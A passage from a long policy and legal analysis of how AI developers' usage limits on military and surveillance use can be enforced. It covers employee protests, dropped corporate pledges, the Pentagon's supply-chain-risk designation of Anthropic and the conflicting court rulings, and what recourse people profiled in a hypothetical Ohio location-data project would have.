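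Grogan argues that models are becoming commodities, and that open models already match commercial ones for most tasks. The interest in Mythos is evidence against this for the most demanding work, but he could still be right about ordinary work. Profiling people from location records is mostly ordinary data analysis, which many models can do. So a developer with the best model has some leverage over advanced cyber operations, but very little over the Ohio file.

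A cautious developer can also cite competition as a reason to keep a government contract. If it leaves, a company with weaker limits will take over, so it might do more good by staying and enforcing what it can. But this argument supports almost any concession, as long as some rival would concede more.

If all suppliers adopted the same limit, the government could not avoid it by switching suppliers. More than 1,000 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking the companies to refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Futurism's *Open Season*. But competitors that agree to refuse a customer may break antitrust law, and each would gain by quietly leaving the agreement.

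### Pressure from staff

A developer's employees can pressure it to refuse a contract, because it needs people who are hard to replace. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google responded by letting the contract expire, but Palantir later took over much of the work and the use continued.

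In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed its classified agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). About one in twenty employees had signed the 2018 petition, compared with roughly one in three hundred this time. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier campaign had months to collect names. Still, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) seems right that the staff's leverage "appears limited".

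This is probably partly because Google now has more to protect. Maven was one contract, whereas by December 2025 Google's Gemini chatbot ran on GenAI.mil, which is open to all of the department's personnel. Google had also just seen from Anthropic's treatment what might happen to a company that refused. Employees had reason to be more careful too, since Google had dismissed dozens in 2024 after sit-ins against the Nimbus contract with Israel.

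In March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They signed in a personal capacity, and Google still made its own deal seven weeks later.

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had objected that Google couldn't veto uses, spent months trying to prevent the deal from inside the company. He drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts and sent them to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says that management had insisted Google wouldn't sign, and that nothing happened with his proposal until Google signed. This is his own account of a campaign that failed. He left, as did others. *‘Google Management Has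 Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director quit over the contracts in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, quit over them in October. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that more staff had left or were preparing to. When someone resigns in protest, the company loses a skilled employee, but it also no longer has that person inside to object to the next contract.

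Pressure may have achieved more at OpenAI. Altman admitted that its deal was "rushed", and within days the company obtained stronger wording on surveillance. Employees, customers and outside critics were all complaining, so it is hard to say whose complaints mattered. The new wording didn't satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and resigned because the company had announced the deal without defining the guardrails.

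In all these cases, employees had heard about the contract from colleagues, the press or the company. They would probably never hear about the Ohio profiles. Google employees warned in their letter that classified uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports. Staff pressure can therefore affect which contracts a company signs, but it does much less to make the company enforce a limit once the work is secret.

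### Limits that companies dropped

A company that doesn't want to enforce a rule can also change it. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity. About eighteen months later it had a defence award worth up to $200 million.

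In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that break international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason. He and Dean had signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. In a summary on his turntrout newsletter, Turner complains that Hassabis still maintains that Google's principles have not changed.

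Google's 2026 contract reportedly bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance only when they are "without human oversight". Turner describes the deal as having no restrictions on either. That is close to true for the Ohio file, because if the analyst reads the profiles and her supervisor signs them off, the department can say that humans oversaw the work.

OpenAI and Google could both defend loosening their limits on military work. OpenAI's blanket ban also ruled out harmless tasks, such as translating field manuals or finding flaws in a military hospital's software. Google could argue that its 2018 pledge didn't anticipate the competition it faced by 2025. But both companies made these changes as military work was becoming more valuable. Anyone relying on a developer's limit should consider that the company may change it before having to enforce it.

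### What moves officials

The people who run the Ohio project mostly want to prevent an attack. If six men who trained abroad later bomb a stadium in Columbus, investigators will ask why the agency didn't search the location file it had. If the agency profiles twelve million people and finds nothing, almost nobody outside will know. Because the work is secret, an official risks much more public blame for doing too little than for doing too much.

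A reviewer who wants to stop a project also depends on the people running it. They write her performance reports and influence her next posting. She can't do her job without a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board could not review the merits of a decision to deny one. The recent dismissals of inspectors general and military lawyers have presumably made these risks feel more real.

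Superiors also influence their staff without threatening anyone. *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, notes that Hegseth has promoted "maximum lethality" and disparaged "stupid rules of engagement". An ambitious officer will infer from such remarks which kind of caution helps a career. Most officials also believe in their mission and trust their colleagues, so a reviewer may approve the profiles without feeling any pressure.

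Officials have reasons to enforce limits too, some of which a company lacks.

Elected leaders can lose office over a scandal, and members of Congress can win attention by exposing one. But voters can punish only what they hear about, and elections can also give leaders a motive to misuse AI. President Nixon's staff kept a list of political enemies and tried to get the IRS to audit people on it. A file showing who attended which rallies in Ohio would be valuable to a campaign.

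In principle, officials can also go to prison, because electronic surveillance without legal authority is a federal crime. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told the Senate about twelve cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. Some resigned or were disciplined, but no prosecution is publicly known. The threat of prosecution is weaker still for the Ohio file, because analysing data an agency has bought may not be a crime. A lawyer's approval weakens it further. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within the Justice Department's legal guidance, even though the department had since withdrawn that guidance.

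Professional military ethics gives service members a reason to respect a limit even when nobody would discover a breach. American service members learn that they must refuse a plainly unlawful order. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In early 2003 the services' top uniformed lawyers objected in writing to legal advice that would have allowed harsh interrogations. The Pentagon's working group adopted much of the advice anyway, and some of the lawyers lost influence because they had objected. Military ethics also gives more guidance on whom a soldier may shoot than on how an analyst may combine commercial records.

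Officials are probably motivated most often by fear of a failed operation, because soldiers can die when equipment fails. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department relied on this fear in the appeals court. The fear gives officials a good reason to test models carefully but no reason to limit a model that works, and the Ohio profiles cause harm when the model works well.

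### Where the interests meet

The interests of developers and the department overlap most on unreliable weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had little time to question the identifications. Commanders want to prevent such accidents, and developers don't want to be publicly associated with them. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, an objection a military tester could have raised for purely military reasons.

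The government and the developer can still disagree about how reliable a weapon must be. An army that loses soldiers every day might accept a drone that picks the wrong target once in a hundred attacks, because more soldiers would die while it waited for a better one. The developer is paid either way and loses little from a delay, so it will tend to be more cautious, sometimes too cautious from a soldier's point of view. Their shared interest in a limit shrinks as the weapons improve, because a commander no longer worries about a drone that reliably hits the targets he chooses, even if he chooses badly.

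The two sides also share an interest in keeping quiet. A developer that discovered the Ohio profiles would have to admit that its model had written them, and the agency would have to explain itself to Congress. Both might prefer that the agency close the project and the company say nothing. That would stop the harm, but the twelve million people would never learn what had happened to them, and another agency could start the same project the next year.

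People whose data the government holds have little influence over either overseer, the government or the developer. They don't pay the developer, and they can't vote against a programme they have never heard of. The ACLU and CDT argued on behalf of people like them in Anthropic's lawsuit, describing how much data the department and other agencies collect, but there was a case to join only because Anthropic and the department were already in a public dispute.

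Foreigners have even less protection, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their limits on surveillance to protect Americans. Suppose an analyst studying a militia collects a foreign shopkeeper's messages by accident. The shopkeeper can't vote in the United States, and neither company had promised him anything. He depends on the law of war, the agency's own rules and the conscience of whoever reads the summary of his messages. Google employees did include foreigners when they wrote that misuse of AI was causing deaths and threatening civil liberties "at home and abroad".

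## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

Suppose Anthropic had somehow learned of the Ohio profiles and told the Department of War to stop making them. The department's mildest response would have been to buy another company's model. It could also have ended its agreement with Anthropic, excluded the company's products as a security risk, or tried to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Each of these responses would have needed a stronger legal justification than the one before.

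### Changing supplier

An agency needs very little justification to change supplier. It decides what to buy, so it can make "any lawful use" a condition and turn away developers that refuse. If it already has a contract, the standard terms usually let it end the contract for its own convenience and pay for the work done so far, without claiming that the supplier did anything wrong. A Lawfare article argues that, in Anthropic's case, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

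The First Amendment limits this freedom. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised the county's board, which ended his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects contractors like him from losing government work because of what they say, although courts must weigh that right against the government's interests as a customer. So the department can drop a developer for refusing to profile Ohio, but its legal position is much weaker if it drops one for criticising such profiles in a newspaper. Anthropic had both refused the department's terms and criticised them in public.

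An agency can also debar a supplier, which normally keeps it out of all federal contracting for up to three years. The agency needs a cause, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond. Declining a proposed contract term would not normally be sufficient cause. The department did not use this procedure against Anthropic.

### Excluding a supplier as a security risk

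10 U.S.C. 3252 gives the secretary of war a faster way to exclude a supplier. Lawfare traces the law to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service got into the department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. The secretary may use it only against a supply chain risk, which the statute defines as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

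The secretary must first consult procurement officials, and the department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees in Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

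An exclusion under section 3252 is fairly narrow. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that its programmers could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The contractor could not, the Justice Department said, take on Anthropic as a formal subcontractor for such a system.

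Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers almost any information technology the agency buys. It addresses the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a product to spy, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works. The agency's senior acquisition and technology officials must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the agency head must make the same two findings about necessity and milder measures. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency head can act first and give notice afterwards if national security makes the matter urgent.

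Hegseth used both sections. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that letters dated 3 March applied the designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Hegseth treated the section 4713 designation as urgent, so Anthropic had no chance to respond before it took effect.

A company can challenge an exclusion under section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, but a challenge under section 3252 starts in an ordinary trial court, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. In the California trial court, it also challenged President Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's post barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic.

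### Compelling a supplier to serve

The Defense Production Act could let the government keep a model that it would lose by excluding the supplier. The act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has to renew most of its powers every few years. The act lets the president require a company to accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The president has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find the company capable of filling it. President Trump used this power in March 2020 to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. Wilfully refusing such an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

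At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. He never did, so no court has decided whether he could have. The test for national defence would probably have been easy to meet, because courts seldom question a president's judgment on that subject. Anthropic would have had a better argument under the regulations on priority orders, which let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have said that its two limits had applied to every customer from the start. The department could have replied that the terms were not established, because Anthropic had rewritten its usage policy for the government several times.

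The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. This would matter if the department wanted a new model trained to refuse less, rather than the existing Claude Gov without the usage policy, because training a model to order is closer to making a new product than to supplying an existing one. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to write something it objected to, which raises a First Amendment question that no court has settled for AI models.

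An order to supply the existing model would have changed little in practice, because the analyst could already have run the Ohio file without Anthropic knowing. The order would have let her do so without breaking a promise.

Amodei had called the threat and the designation contradictory, and Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), an alert from another law firm, notes the same tension. The department had a partial answer, since an army can depend on a product whose maker it distrusts and would then have good reason to want more control over the maker. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models, it is hard to see why he would consider forcing the company to supply more of them.

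### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March 2026. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the important facts. She accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling doesn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

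For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government did not dispute the second point. On the third, Lin relied largely on officials' own words. Hegseth had complained in a post of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Under Secretary Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

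The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected that claim for several reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the department had called them a security risk. The first talk of a designation came after the negotiations had reached the press. Government lawyers had also written that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the department's terms would not have removed the fear.

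The government asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer. She refused because the measures went well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. They covered every federal agency and, in Hegseth's post, private dealings between Anthropic and any company that worked with the military. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too. In her view, the First Amendment plainly forbids the government from ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer had been reluctant to answer when she asked about this at the hearing.

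**Due process.** The government generally has to give a person a hearing before it damages their reputation and takes away a legal right. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971 to a law under which officials posted the names of heavy drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. Similarly, the designation labelled Anthropic an adversary and took away its right to compete for government work, and the company had no chance to object beforehand. Lin thought this mattered because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected, about whether it could reach a deployed model. She also saw no emergency that would have justified acting without a hearing.

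Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at hidden hostile acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. A supplier "does not become a potential adversary" by asking probing questions or being stubborn. She reasoned that if the secretary could exclude any company he found too difficult to trust, the statute's limits on his power would have no effect.

The department had also skipped steps. Neither its records nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed a milder measure. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one working day after Hegseth ordered the designation in a post. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

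The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

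The outcome depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and similar acts. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later petition. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant.

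The majority then considered whether Hegseth had enough evidence. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

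The evidence also included the Anthropic executive's conversation with a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought the conversation had given the department real reason to doubt Claude's reliability. Lin had given it little weight because Anthropic took no action afterward.

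The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaints about procedure and speech. It held that any failure to hear the company first was harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. On speech, it essentially found that the department acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

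Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that at the hearing in May, Henderson saw no evidence of malice and asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed some evidence that his client was "a bad actor". She also thought the department had not supported a finding of any supply chain risk, let alone a significant one.

#### Which reading of section 4713 is better?

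Henderson's view has some support in the text. A general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it, and sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it was worried about.

The majority can point to the text as well. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, and "any person" is broader than the "adversary" of the older section 3252. Courts usually assume that Congress makes such changes in wording deliberately. The majority's reading also makes practical sense for some products. If the software for a ship's missile defence radar stopped working whenever it couldn't confirm its licence over the internet, a commander would want it removed, even though the supplier may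 have added the check only to prevent piracy.

The majority's definition of "manipulate" covers nearly every AI supplier. OpenAI runs classifiers that can block the department's requests, and every large developer trains its models to refuse some things. If arranging how a product works counts as manipulating it, they all manipulate their products, and only the requirement to make findings about risk and milder measures keeps the secretary from excluding them. That requirement limits him very little if courts defer to him on both findings.

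The ruling also blurs the difference between a contractual promise and a trained refusal. The dispute began over two limits in a usage policy, and a usage policy doesn't change what software does. The majority's argument about manipulation is strongest for tasks that Claude refuses, and those may not include any kind of domestic surveillance.

### How two courts reached opposite results

The government says the rulings are compatible. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". Katsas agreed that the statutes differ. That difference explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also saw the facts differently.

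| Question | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| What does Anthropic control? | Nothing after delivery, and the department tests each new model | What Claude learns to refuse, and any later version |
| What do open limits suggest? | That the company is not a saboteur | That the company shapes how Claude works |
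| Why did the department act? | Largely because of public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Did the lack of a prior hearing matter? | Yes | No |

Different wording in two statutes can explain the first two rows but not the last two. Each court has some good evidence on motive. In the majority's favor, Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting and tied it to a contract term, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, whatever it had said to the press. But a customer who only wanted different terms had no need to bar every federal agency and contractor from dealing with the company, which supports Lin. She was judging those broader measures as well as a designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation.

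The disagreement over the hearing is harder to explain. On 18 August, a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company without proper notice. The panel refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case decided that a response would have made no difference. Section 4713 allows urgent action without prior notice, which may distinguish the two cases, but the day after Hegseth declared the urgency, Michael wrote that a deal was "very close".

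### Where the cases stand

The section 4713 designation is still in force, since the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and left it in place in September. The department can therefore keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The California injunction blocks the president's order and the section 3252 designation, but Lin's case did not include the section 4713 designation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported after the September ruling that the injunction kept the ban lifted, which is true only of the two measures it covers.

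On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice it was entitled to, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

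A think tank aligned with President Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon that cites Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a reading of "manipulate" that could apply to most of the software industry.

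Full-court rehearings are rare. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still thinks one is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample and don't show how often the court refused requests for a rehearing. The court doesn't seem to have made any decision public by the start of December. Even if it agrees to rehear the case, the designation would stay in force in the meantime unless the judges also suspended it.

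In California, Lin refused to delay her injunction for even seven days, noting that the government had already complied with the earlier version for five months. The government had appealed that earlier injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal of the August judgment has been reported.

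### What this means for a developer that declares its limits

Suppose a new developer wants to sell its model to the department and announces in advance that it won't let the department use the model to profile Americans without individual suspicion. It trains the model to refuse such requests and says so in its sales documents.

If the September ruling stands, that announcement could help the department exclude the supplier. The training counts as manipulation, the sales documents prove it was deliberate, and a good motive is no defence. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. The heads of other agencies could use the same section, including the one in charge of the federal police agency that wants the Ohio profiles.

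The ruling also gives the developer poor incentives, because its safest commercial choice would be to have no limit. If the developer kept the limit without disclosing it, the department would discover the refusal during an operation, and a hidden function looks much more like sabotage than an announced one. The developer could instead move the limit from the model to the contract, where the argument about manipulation is weaker, but it would then depend on the department's good faith.

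The developer would be much safer if the full court required evidence of a hostile purpose. The department could still refuse to buy from it or end its contract, but the developer would keep its other work with military contractors. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of a $2 billion exclusion meant an expected loss of $100 million. If such a ruling reduced the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $20 million.

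The full court might instead rule only on procedure. The developer would then get notice and a chance to correct mistakes like the one in Michael's memorandum, but the secretary could still exclude it after hearing its response. In Hesai's case the court sent the decision back to the government without cancelling it, so the label stayed while officials reconsidered.

Lin's judgment, if it survives, protects the developer in a different way, by barring the government from punishing the company for arguing in public that such profiles are wrong. But Lin relied heavily on what officials had posted and written about Anthropic's attitude. A more careful secretary could refuse the same terms, document the milder measures he had considered and say nothing about the company's opinions. The developer would then have much less evidence of retaliation, even if the secretary's motives were the same.

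None of these rulings would settle what happens if the department decides to compel a developer to supply its model. An announced limit might help the developer in that case, because a limit that every customer has seen from the beginning is easier to present as an established term of sale.

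## Recourse outside the agency and the supplier

Anthropic could challenge its designation in court because the Department of War had notified it by letter, but nobody notifies the people in the Ohio file.

Suppose one of them is a nurse in Dayton who shares a two-family house with a man who once visited the militia's camp abroad. Because their phones spend the night in the same building, the model assigns his phone to her, and the agency's profile of her now includes a trip she never made. The agency passes her name to other agencies, and airport staff begin to search her bags every time she flies, without telling her why.

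### Going to court

A federal court will hear the nurse's case only if she can show that the government has injured her or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they often phoned people abroad whom the government was likely to be monitoring. Some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs couldn't create one by spending money to avoid surveillance they only suspected.

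The ACLU got further in its challenge to the bulk collection of phone records, but only because Edward Snowden had leaked a court order addressed to Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer. The nurse has no such document. The airport searches do injure her, but staff search people for many reasons, and she can't connect her searches to a profile she doesn't know about.

An error in a government file may not count as an injury that a person can sue over. The credit bureau TransUnion used software that compared people's names with a Treasury list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and it wrongly flagged thousands of people because they shared a name with someone on the list. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue because TransUnion had sent the alerts to businesses, but another 6,332 could not because their alerts had stayed in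 the company's files. On this reasoning, people in Ohio whose inaccurate profiles never left the agency couldn't sue over the mistakes, though they could still argue that the profiling itself invaded their privacy.

People the police arrest often find out more. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to blurry security footage. The detectives showed him the pictures, so he knew what had gone wrong and could sue. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. Federal prosecutors must tell criminal defendants when they use evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. No similar statute covers location data that agencies buy.

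Even if the nurse learns about the profile, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security if it became public. If the case can't go ahead without that evidence, the judge dismisses it. Suing the developer instead might not help. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who said that Jeppesen Dataplan, a subsidiary of Boeing, had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be interrogated and tortured. The judges thought that any trial would risk exposing secrets.

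Rahinah Ibrahim did win a case of this kind. She was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford when police stopped her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because she was on the government's No Fly List. She was on the list because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. The government invoked state secrets during the lawsuit, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until 2014. Most people in the Ohio file would know less than Ibrahim, who knew from the start that she had been unable to fly.

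### Complaining to an inspector or to the developer

The nurse can write to an inspector general without proving anything. The Patriot Act requires the Justice Department's inspector general to take complaints about civil liberties and report on them to Congress twice a year. But an inspector general decides which complaints to investigate and may be unable to tell her whether a profile exists. She can report only that airport staff keep searching her bags, which gives nobody much reason to look at an intelligence agency's location data.

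The Department of Homeland Security has a separate complaints programme for travellers that can correct a mistaken match with a watch list. The programme neither confirms nor denies that a complainant was on a list, except in some cases where the government has barred the person from flying. A correction might stop the searches, but the inaccurate profile would still be in the agency's files.

She has even less chance of enforcing the developer's usage policy. Suppose a newspaper reveals the project and names the model, and she reads in the usage policy that customers may not track people without their consent. The policy is part of an agreement between the developer and its customer, and she is not a party to it. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give outsiders that right, and they are especially reluctant when one party is the government.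 In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug companies for overcharging its clinics, even though the companies had signed contracts with the federal government that capped prices for such clinics.

The nurse can still ask the developer to enforce its usage policy. But if the model runs on a classified network, the developer may not have known about the project until the newspaper reported it.

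### What an employee may report

Most people who know about the Ohio profiles work for the agency or one of its suppliers. An analyst at the agency who thinks the profiles are illegal can lawfully tell Congress, but she can't simply phone a senator's office with the details. A 1998 law lets staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the analyst may approach the committees herself, after notifying the agency's head and getting directions on how to protect the secrets.

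An agency's head can delay this process. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from the committees for weeks. The committees knew it existed because the inspector general told them.

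An urgent concern also can't be a difference of opinion about policy. Once the agency's lawyers have approved the Ohio profiles, the analyst's superiors could describe her objection as one. The agency isn't allowed to punish her for using the official route, but if it does, she can generally seek redress only within the executive branch.

In October 2025 Hegseth signed a memo requiring most of the department's offices to get approval before communicating with Congress, according to CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*. The memo exempts the inspector general's office and concerns staff "acting in their official capacity", so it shouldn't prevent anyone from making a protected report as an individual, though a junior analyst who has read it may still decide not to make one.

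#### Employees of the developer

An engineer at the developer has different protection. If she works on an ordinary military contract, her company may not dismiss or demote her for reporting a related violation of law, abuse of authority or serious danger to public safety. She can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, or managers at her company who investigate misconduct. She still may not give classified details to anyone without the right clearance. The statute excludes work for intelligence agencies, so an engineer who came across the profiles at one of them would have to use the same route as the analyst.

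Congress wrote neither law with usage policies in mind. If the profiles are legal but the developer's contract forbids them, the engineer could tell her managers that the customer has broken the contract. But breaking a contract isn't necessarily a violation of law, so her protection might depend on whether she could call the project an abuse of authority. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some developer employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

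American courts don't let an employee who gave classified information to a reporter argue in defence that the public needed to know. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, helped with a complaint to the defence inspector general about a wasteful surveillance programme and spoke to congressional staff before he contacted a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. The case largely collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career.

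Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, one of the bills that senators introduced in June 2026, would give staff a clearer way to report AI misuse. According to Gizmodo, it would protect whistleblowers and require detailed records of military decisions. MeriTalk says it would provide confidential and anonymous channels for staff to report misuse, safety concerns or violations of civil liberties. Under the bill, the analyst could report the Ohio profiles as a violation of civil liberties even if her agency's lawyers had called them legal.

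### What Congress already learns

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", so some members may hear of the Ohio profiles without a whistleblower, but they can't easily tell the nurse. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of phone records years before Snowden's leaks, but in 2011 he could only warn the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law.

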